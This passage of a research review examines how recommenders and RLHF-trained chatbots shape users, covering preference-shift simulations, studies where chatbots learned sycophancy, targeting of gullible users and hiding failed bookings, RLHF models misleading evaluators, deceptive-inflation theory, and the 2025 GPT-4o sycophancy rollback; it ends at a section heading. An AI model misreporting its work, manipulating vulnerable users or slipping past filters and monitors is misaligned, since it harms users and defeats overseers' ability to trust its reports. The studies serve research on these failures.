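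One remedy from other settings might also work for recommender systems. Designers could build a model of the user's tastes at the start and reward the system for the clicks this model predicts, not for the user's real clicks. But if Nora later became interested in politics through a friend, the system would still treat her as uninterested in it.

### Penalising the shift

Carroll and colleagues tried to discourage a recommender from changing its users' tastes, while allowing for changes that would happen anyway. They simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle and gradually moved towards whatever the users expected to see. Users chose more predictably at some points on the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The researchers chose this set-up to give a recommender that planned ahead an incentive to change its users.

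They judged each recommendation by three sets of preferences: those the user had at the time, those the user started with, and those the user would have developed with random recommendations. They used the last set to approximate the user's preferences without a recommender. Ordinary systems maximised engagement according to the first set only, while penalised systems gave all three equal weight.

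| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next click only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next click only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-run system earned the most engagement by moving nearly all users to one part of the circle, where they enjoyed things they would not have enjoyed originally. The ordinary next-click system moved them in the same direction, but less far. Adding the penalty to the long-run system largely prevented this shift. It also reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the ordinary long-run system, though the researchers call the loss slight. The high totals are less impressive than they look, because the researchers trained the penalised systems to increase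 exactly what those totals measure.

A company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices and predict how they would change. They then trained both long-run systems on users simulated by this model. The penalised system still did far better by the true preferences, with a total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the ordinary one. But the model estimated the ordinary system's total at 7.17, so a company relying on the model would have picked the better system and badly underestimated the harm done by the other.

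### Changing who the users are

A recommender can also improve its results by changing who uses it. Suppose it predicts the clicks of half its users with 90% accuracy and those of the other half with 50% accuracy, for an average of 70%. If it drives away the less predictable half, its average accuracy rises to 90%, even though it hasn't improved its predictions or changed anyone's preferences.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied whether systems that are supposed to ignore the future can still learn to exploit their effects on users. They call an incentive hidden if a learning system behaves as though it didn't exist. They were concerned that a small change in training might lead the system to act on it.

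In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting. Defecting adds 0.5 to its reward in the current round and takes 1 away from its reward in the next. The researchers set the agent to consider only the current round, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. They then added population-based training, in which many copies of an agent learn in parallel and copies of the best regularly replace the worst fifth. Agents trained in large populations often learned to cooperate. Each copy still ignored the future, but the copies that had cooperated earlier now had higher scores, so they survived. Even without this selection, a version of Q-learning set to ignore the future kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

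Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Seeing an article on a topic made users more interested in it, and they used the site more or less often depending on how much they liked what it showed them. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Users' interests shifted with or without population-based training, because the researchers had built this into the simulation. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, the mix of users changed faster, and interests changed faster and further. This extra shift in interests appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the site.

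One attempted fix was to move each copy between separate simulated worlds, so that it wouldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site. The result suggests that a company could start with recommenders that consider only the next click, regularly keep whichever version has the best figures, and unintentionally select for long-term influence.

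### Evidence from real platforms

These simulations can't show how much real recommenders change people, because the researchers programmed the effect into each one. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much real recommenders influence preferences in unwanted or manipulative ways. Randomised experiments on real platforms have since provided some evidence.

The clearest sign of a real shift comes from a seven-week experiment on X, formerly Twitter, reported by PsyPost (2026). It ran in the summer of 2023 with 4,965 active users in the United States. At the time, users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and a feed that an algorithm selected and ordered. The researchers found that the algorithm moved users' political opinions to the right but had no significant effect on polarisation or on which party people identified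 with.

The researchers told PsyPost that earlier experiments had only switched an algorithm off for people who might have been using it for years. Such an experiment could easily miss a lasting change, since people whose views had already shifted might keep their new views after the algorithm was switched off. The X experiment also tested the effect of switching the algorithm on.

This is evidence that a deployed recommender can change people's opinions, but not that the recommender gained by doing so. The algorithm may have promoted posts that attracted engagement, changing opinions as a side effect, like the app that offers Nora political videos because she already watches them. The experiment also measured people's political opinions, which are not the same as their preferences about what to see on X.

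Other recent experiments have measured what people watch. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studied 8.5 million Netflix users. Better recommendations led people to watch more, rely more on recommendations, and shift from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. Viewing figures alone can't show whether the users' tastes changed or the users found more of what they already liked.

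A recommender can also change while its users stay the same. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a large experiment in which a short-video platform ran a temporary campaign that changed the content shown to a randomly chosen group. The users responded to videos that the algorithm would otherwise have shown them less often, and the algorithm learned from their responses. After the campaign ended, the algorithm's recommendations to them remained different and reinforced the patterns of engagement that the campaign was supposed to weaken. The experiment shows a lasting change in what the algorithm offered these users, which someone who looked only at their behaviour might have mistaken for a change in their preferences.

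None of these experiments shows a deployed recommender changing people's preferences because doing so earns it more engagement. Showing this would require a difficult comparison. Kasirzadeh and Evans define a system as exploiting its influence if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. Researchers can simulate that world, but on a real platform they would have to estimate what the system would have learned there.

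### Whose preferences count?

Suppose researchers could measure exactly how a recommender changes its users. They would still have to decide which changes to count as improvements. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues set out this problem formally. In an assistance game, the parameter θ describes what a person wants and never changes. In their model, θ describes her cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change it. The probability of what happens next is

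P(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

Here *s* and θ are the current states of the world and the person, *a* is the AI's action, and *s*′ and θ′ are the states that follow. The person's reward for the step is R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), so the same event can be good under one θ and bad under another. To add up the rewards over time, a designer has to choose which θ to use at each step. Treating θ as part of the world doesn't settle this, because the designer must still decide whether to credit the AI for a higher score it achieved by changing the person.

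In the paper's main example, an AI chooses each day whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob starts as a sceptic, who rates each showing at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who rates each showing at +100. A day without conspiracy theories turns him back into a sceptic, and is worth 0 to him in either state. The AI plans for three days. The table shows the best policy by four standards.

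| Preferences used to judge each day | If Bob starts as a sceptic | If Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has that day | Show every day (−100 + 100 + 100 = 100) | Show every day (300) |
| Those he has at the end | Show every day (300) | Show every day (300) |
| Those he had at the start | Never show (0) | Show every day (300) |
| Those he would have had without the AI | Never show (0) | Show on the first day only (100) |

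Long-run recommenders roughly judge each day by Bob's preferences that day, since they count clicks as they happen. The AI accepts one bad day in exchange for two good ones. Over two days it would only break even, so its choice depends on how far ahead it plans.

Judging everything by his final preferences gives the AI even more freedom, because the sceptic's objection on the first day doesn't count. Showing him a conspiracy theory would be worthwhile even if the AI planned for just one day. This standard is appealing because people often judge things better in hindsight, but it fails when the AI has influenced that later judgment. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF works similarly, since annotators compare responses after reading them.

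Judging the AI by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts as a sceptic. But if he starts as a believer, the AI keeps him one, even though he would lose interest if left alone. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. A developer who learns a person's reward function once and then trains an AI on it for a long time may cause the same problem. Updating the reward function may not help, because if the AI has kept Bob a believer, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

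If the AI judges by the preferences the believer would have had without it, it avoids this lock-in. It shows him one conspiracy theory, because he would still have been a believer that day, and then stops. This looks like the best of the four approaches, but it sometimes produces bad results too. Derek, for example, ends up as an unhappy poet.

It also blocks welcome changes. Suppose the AI invites Bob to join a running group instead of showing him conspiracy theories. He hates the idea and rates his first run at −100, but that one run makes him a keen runner who rates each invitation at +100, though he loses interest after a day without one. The numbers are the same as before, so each standard recommends the same policy. If Bob starts out hating running, the AI never invites him under the two standards that protected him from conspiracy theories, but gets him to exercise under the two that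 turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with variations on this story, and conclude that the formal structure of a case may not be enough to identify the right standard.

The model also doesn't specify what counts as a change of preferences. Someone who has just had breakfast doesn't want another one, and a person who learns that a restaurant has closed no longer wants to go there. Neither person's values seem to have changed, but a system that learns from their choices may infer a new preference in each case. Distinguishing changes in appetite or belief from changes in preference requires another normative assumption.

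### Education, persuasion and legitimate influence

The running group illustrates a common objection to treating influence as a problem. Teachers, therapists and friends also change what people want, and people are often grateful to them later. Carroll and colleagues agree that influence may be the main purpose of a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing an AI's incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to keep them fixed. They often prefer removing the incentive, because people should still be able to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. It is hard to find a test that separates legitimate influence from illegitimate influence.

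Carroll and colleagues propose a criterion they call unambiguous desirability, under which an AI may influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. It would allow a maths tutor if the pupil already values the lessons a little and would later value them a lot. It rules out conspiracy theories, because Bob the sceptic objects, but it rules out the running group for the same reason. An objection under any one of the possible sets of preferences is enough to rule out a change, so doing nothing is often the only policy allowed. In such cases, Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

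Another test would use people's preferences about their own preferences. Before anyone invites him to run, Bob may dislike running but wish he enjoyed it. He probably doesn't wish he believed in conspiracy theories. Unlike the numbers in the table, this wish distinguishes the two cases. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such wishes directly, and suggest extending it so that people can rate changes from one reward function to another. But the test has limits. Children don't always want the education they later value, and an AI that can change what people want may also be able to change what they wish they wanted.

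A designer could also look at how the change came about. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues proposed a definition of manipulation under which a message is suspect if it works by bypassing a person's rational deliberation. This definition is useful for judging a chatbot's arguments but harder to apply to a feed. A recommender could show Nora only accurate, well-argued articles, each of which would pass the test, and still mislead her into changing her views by leaving out every article from the other side.

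Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, propose judging an AI's influence by whether people keep their long-term ability to control their own lives. They argue that an AI that tries to do what people intend will tend to shape those intentions, and that people have no natural protection against this because they can feel in control when they aren't. In their simulations, an AI could drastically change people's goals even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They therefore want designers to measure loss of agency separately from how well an AI satisfies people, and to penalise that loss directly.

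By this test, the running group is acceptable if Bob can easily leave, and a feed that gradually narrows what he can imagine wanting is not. But people make many choices that permanently limit their future options, such as having children, and don't usually regard those limits as harm. Mitelut and colleagues also argue that AI systems will increasingly have to make these judgements, since people won't be able to predict the long-term effects themselves. Bob would then have to rely on an AI to judge whether an AI had restricted his future choices.

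Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people, such as good teachers, regularly help others in acceptable ways without a theory of which version of a person should have the final word. But they point out that even designers who cared only about users' welfare would face all these difficulties, and that companies build real systems under commercial pressures that often conflict with that welfare.

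## Language models trained to win people's approval

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings has much the same incentive as a recommender system, but it can write whatever earns a good rating from the person reading it, while a recommender can only choose among existing posts and videos. In 2024, two groups of researchers tested what language models learn from imperfect raters. One group simulated users who rewarded harmful advice, which breaks the assumption that people's ratings reflect what they really want. The other hired real people and gave them only a few minutes to check each answer, so they could not be assumed to know enough to judge it.

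### Training on thumbs up

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the model talked to simulated users. The researchers then trained it on the conversations that earned a clear thumbs up or thumbs down, and used the new version in the next round. They stopped when the ratings no longer rose and evaluated the version with the highest ratings, since a company would probably choose that one.

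The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), makes replies that got a thumbs up more likely and replies that got a thumbs down less likely. KTO needs only ratings of single replies, which are what companies get from ordinary users, rather than the paired comparisons used in RLHF. Early runs with a different method produced similar behaviour, and the researchers blame that behaviour on the imperfect ratings rather than the algorithm.

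Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What tended to earn good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Not admitting that a booking had failed | Claim success, discourage the trip, or act as if it had never tried |
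| Advice on a risky choice | Getting the user to do something harmful, which the user then enjoyed | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to get the chatbot a thumbs down. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through. At other times it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or asked for more details as though nothing had gone wrong.

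The therapy and politics results are examples of sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Before this training, the model already often agreed with users about politics, but it rarely encouraged harmful wishes. It began to do so within a few rounds. KTO depends on chance differences between the model's replies and cannot search for manipulative ones. Slightly more indulgent replies must therefore have earned better ratings and become more common, until the model was writing replies that its earlier training had taught it to avoid.

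### Two users in a hundred

Few people in therapy would give a thumbs up to a therapist who told them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users, who gave good ratings for good advice, and a small share of "gameable" users, from whom a chatbot could get good ratings by harmful means. Descriptions of the gameable users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while those of the others hinted that they were independent.

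Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the descriptions didn't reveal that these users were gullible.

To see why such a small minority can matter, suppose 98 users give a thumbs up to honest advice and a thumbs down to encouragement, while the other two do the opposite.

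| What the chatbot does | Thumbs up minus thumbs down |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 98 − 2 = 96 |
| Encourages everyone | 2 − 98 = −96 |
| Encourages only the two gameable users | 100 |

The chatbot can read what each person writes and respond accordingly, so it can raise its score with the two vulnerable users without lowering it with the rest. If it had to treat everyone alike, the majority's feedback would protect those two.

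Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. The researchers gave their trained models two existing tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Scores often changed little, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behaviour. Language models that read the training conversations, which only the developer has, could recognise blatant encouragement but sometimes missed subtler manipulation.

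Paid annotators are somewhat safer from targeting. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But when annotators talk to the model themselves, it can learn something about them from the conversation.

### When safeguards backfire

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to each round of training. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, the chatbot remained harmful in therapy conversations. But its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer relying on them might have thought the problem was solved.

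They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and reject harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a set of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they used the rejected conversations to train the chatbot what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

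In the booking setting, filtering made the problem subtler. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, which users would eventually have discovered. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for example with a remark about the weather, which the judge was less likely to flag. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

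These experiments can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves, because the researchers decided how their simulated users would respond. They call the setting with risky choices unrealistic, since simulated users who took the chatbot's bad advice had a good experience. They didn't test real users because of cost and ethical problems. The conversations were also short. When the researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbot wasn't much more harmful than before.

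The result with 2% of users makes some of these limits less important, because it requires only that a few people respond badly to flattery or encouragement. The behaviour also appeared outside Llama, in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. All these models are now over two years old, and none was among the most capable when it was released. Better training methods could make a newer model more effective at manipulation, as the researchers expect, but it might also start with stronger habits of honesty, a possibility their experiments don't address.

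### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested with real people whether RLHF makes a model right more often or only better at seeming right.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each evaluator could read the story and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests on it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

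For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward matched evaluators' judgements almost as well as the evaluators matched one another.

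RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often.

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

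The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so both sides of each comparison use the same questions. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The evaluators were as diligent with the RLHF-trained models as with the originals. They used their full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the programming task after RLHF. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. The programming model's code became denser, with fewer separate functions. Evaluators found it harder to read and relied more on their own tests,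 which the faulty programs often passed.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers instead of the imperfect rewards. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. A method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity did little better on the misleading programs than guessing, which scores 50%. The method had scored 99.3% on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

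### The missing story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reported serious faults in the reading experiment. Carroll had also co-led the experiments with simulated users, so he was unlikely to dismiss the danger. He and his colleagues had planned to build on the work of Wen and colleagues, but noticed that their reproduction of the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

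They found that training had cut the stories to roughly a tenth of their average length. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story. Because the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model could not detect whether it had, training could only improve how the argument sounded.

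Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, used the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model while keeping the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests the original result also depended on the older model or on other details.

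This is strong evidence against the claim that the misleading behaviour came from standard practice, at least for the reading task. But Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. In the programming task, training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answer length, which may have encouraged dense code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of their critique posted on the forum LessWrong, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming.

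Wen's group replies in the same post that popular training software often cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They still consider the behaviour unintended, though they accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended. The reply is hard to reconcile with their original description of the training as standard, because the original work mentioned neither restriction. Still, real people did approve more wrong answers from these models. The experiment shows that training can make a model more misleading when nothing in the reward depends on the facts, but it doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

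Some later research supports this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading someone with statements that are literally true). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies which features of preference data cause such changes.

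### Raters who see only the log

Chandna and colleagues consider the missing story a bug, but people who rate AI systems often can't see everything either. A ChatGPT user usually doesn't read the web pages behind an answer, and Nora wouldn't see her assistant's failed attempt to submit an application. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF teaches a model in such cases.

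Let *s* be everything that happens while the assistant works, *o* the part that the rater sees, and G(*s*) the true value of *s* to her. She doesn't know *s*, but after seeing *o* she gives each possibility a probability B(*s* | *o*). The assistant's work then appears to be worth

G_obs(*o*) = Σ B(*s* | *o*) G(*s*)

where the sum runs over everything that might have happened. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater is Boltzmann-rational about these apparent values, so she has no biases of the kind psychologists study. Standard RLHF treats her as though she saw everything. Given enough comparisons, it learns to maximise how good the work looks to her.

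One of their examples concerns an assistant that installs a software package. The rater sees only a log, which records failures but is normally empty after a success. If the log is empty, she can't tell whether the assistant succeeded or never tried. The assistant can also produce a long, detailed log, which proves that the installation worked but annoys her. Suppose an installation succeeds 90% of the time. A success with an empty log is worth 5 to her, a success with the long log 4, a failure −1, and no attempt 0.

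| What the assistant does | True value | How it looks to a suspicious rater | How it looks to a trusting rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Installs quietly | 4.4 | 0.35 | 3.95 |
| Installs with the long log | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The suspicious rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means success, so silence looks worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to her. The trusting rater puts the chance at 90%, so silence looks worth 4.5. The assistant learns to install nothing if the trusting rater gives the feedback, and to produce the long log if the suspicious one does. What it learns switches when the rater puts the chance of success at 70%, where silence looks worth 3.5. Whatever the rater believes, training never favours the quiet installation, although it would be best for her, because not trying produces the same silence without the risk of a visible failure.

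Lang and colleagues call the result with the trusting rater deceptive inflation. A policy shows this fault if it makes the rater overestimate its work more than the truly best policy does and also looks better to her. They call the result with the suspicious rater overjustification. A policy shows this fault if it makes the rater underestimate its work less than the truly best policy does but is worth less to her. They prove that RLHF can go wrong in this way only through these two faults, provided the same events always look the same to the rater. If the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best one doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of the faults compared with the truly best one.

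In the interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, gave Filan examples from his childhood, when his parents told him to clean the house and he wanted to play. Sweeping dirt under the couch was deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents, who were watching television, would see him working was overjustification. Filan suggested that people worried about what an AI is doing might welcome overjustification, because it keeps them better informed even though they lose something by it.

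Raters may need to be very suspicious before training stops rewarding concealment. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the assistant can run a command that hides error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the rater, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0. If the log shows no error message, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or made no attempt. If she thinks a hidden failure has probability *p*, the log looks worth −6*p* to her, so training favours hiding a failure over admitting it unless *p* is more than 5/6, or about 83%.

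The booking chatbot similarly learned to get better ratings by concealing an error that the user couldn't see. Choosing raters without psychological biases wouldn't solve this problem, because the raters in the theory already have none.

A system could instead take account of what the rater believes. In the installation example, it could then work out the true value of each outcome from her ratings. This wouldn't work in the example with hidden errors, because a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Her ratings therefore can't show how much she minds the difference. In four small simulated tests, correcting for the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four. The correction requires a good model of what each rater believes about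 what she can't see, which would be hard to obtain outside such simple examples.

### Does a trained model want approval?

The chatbots in these experiments may have learned to win approval without wanting it or working out how to get it. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that models trained by reinforcement learning usually shouldn't be thought of as seeking reward. He says that reward changes a model by strengthening whatever led to it, much as practice strengthens a skill, and that the model needn't care about the reward itself.

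Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's tendency to notice rubbish, pick it up and put it away. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself. But Turner sees no reason why it would, because training has strengthened its decisions about rubbish, not about buttons. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it would change the robot into one that no longer puts rubbish away.

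One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner answers that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet it didn't produce animals that care mainly about passing them on. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects for seeking red objects as strongly as for seeking reward.

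Some theorems do guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, including the one that covers the simple Q-learning recommender that polarised its users. Turner points out that these theorems depend on conditions that don't hold for a general agent in the real world, which would soon destroy itself if it had to try every possible action at least once.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limits his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from rewards without using a model of the world to plan. Wen and colleagues used such a method. KTO learns from ratings in a different way, but Turner draws a similar lesson for any training signal that works by adjusting a model. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans to maximise reward, would seize control of its reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization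 target*, the writer Gwern has argued against Turner that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

Turner also says that he had not yet analysed what happens when developers train a language model on text and then use reinforcement learning. This gap is important because his robot has no thoughts about reward that early training could strengthen, whereas a language model has already learned about ratings, reward and people who seek approval from text before anyone rates its replies. If the model sometimes writes a reply because it predicts that the user will like it, a good rating could strengthen that way of choosing replies.

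The experiments show that training can strengthen behaviour that wins approval, but not that any model deliberately pursued approval. The therapy chatbot might have learned to do whatever earns a thumbs up, or it might have learned to encourage people who sound dependent. Both lead to the same replies in training. Researchers could test which it learned by telling the chatbot that one dependent-sounding user gives a thumbs up only to frank warnings. If it pursued approval, it would switch to warnings, but if it had only learned to encourage such people, it would probably keep encouraging that user.

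Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intention by having a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, which it hadn't done in training. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even in situations designed to make this hard to argue. It was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit, and in rare cases it gave harmful motives without claiming to help the user. The researchers compare its justifications to the way people reason towards a conclusion they already favour. They warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer, so this evidence can't establish whether the chatbot was pursuing approval.

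Emmons told Filan that he and his colleagues deliberately left the agent's thoughts out of their definition of deceptive inflation. Under that definition, a model that learns by trial and error to make people overestimate its work counts as deceptive, whether or not it represents their beliefs. A chatbot that encourages a user to take drugs does the same immediate harm in either case.

Whether a model has learned a habit or is pursuing approval matters for predicting what it will do next. A model with a learned habit will probably repeat it in situations like those in training, and Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour often spread from one of their settings to another. A model that pursued approval could also invent methods that nobody had rewarded, such as threatening a rater. Many of the formal results about riggable learning and overriding describe agents that by definition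 calculate the best policy, so they apply more directly to a model that pursues approval. However, Krueger and colleagues' experiments with recommenders showed that selection can favour long-term influence even when no individual system plans for it.

*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the state an agent aims for from the measure of success that shaped it. The two can diverge when training ends, because the measure then stops changing the agent. A chatbot that nobody retrains keeps the habits it learned from ratings, but new ratings no longer affect it. If the company keeps training on fresh ratings, any reply that pleases users becomes more common in the next version, whether or not the model has any notion of approval.

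## The 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of feedback Williams and colleagues had simulated the year before. The updated chatbot flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

ChatGPT then ran on a model called GPT-4o and had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored usage and users' reactions, and by Sunday had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week and a fuller one,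 *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. According to the fuller account, the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

### How the ratings entered training

OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning on a combination of reward signals, which measure, for example, whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

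An extra signal can change what a model learns even if the existing signals stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives a candid comment on Nora's cover letter 10 points and a flattering one 4. An added signal based on ratings gives the candid comment 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid comment scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 and the flattering one scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5. If the main signal's weight falls below 40%, the flattering comment scores higher. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

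OpenAI knows that it added the ratings signal and that the finished model was more sycophantic. It suspects that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

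OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. In its first account, it had said more definitely that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account describes retraining the model without the ratings, which would have tested the explanation. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, goes further and reports that the company blamed the flattery on overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

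### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI tests new versions of ChatGPT before releasing them. The update did well on fixed sets of questions. It also went through an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results, and those users seemed to like it. The safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. None of the tests that informed the launch measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

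The A/B test couldn't independently check the ratings because it relied on thumbs up and thumbs down, choices between pairs of replies, and how people used the chatbot. If training had taught the model to win approval, approval would rise in the test whether or not the replies were more useful. OpenAI was in a similar position to the robot that asks its supervisor's opinion in the room with the drug.

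The only warning came from what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to each new version. Some staff thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive figures over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It would test for sycophancy before releases, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose between several default personalities. A single compliment is less likely to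 raise long-term satisfaction, but a chatbot could still raise it by lowering people's standards. Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in judging an AI by people's final preferences.

### Flattery before and after the update

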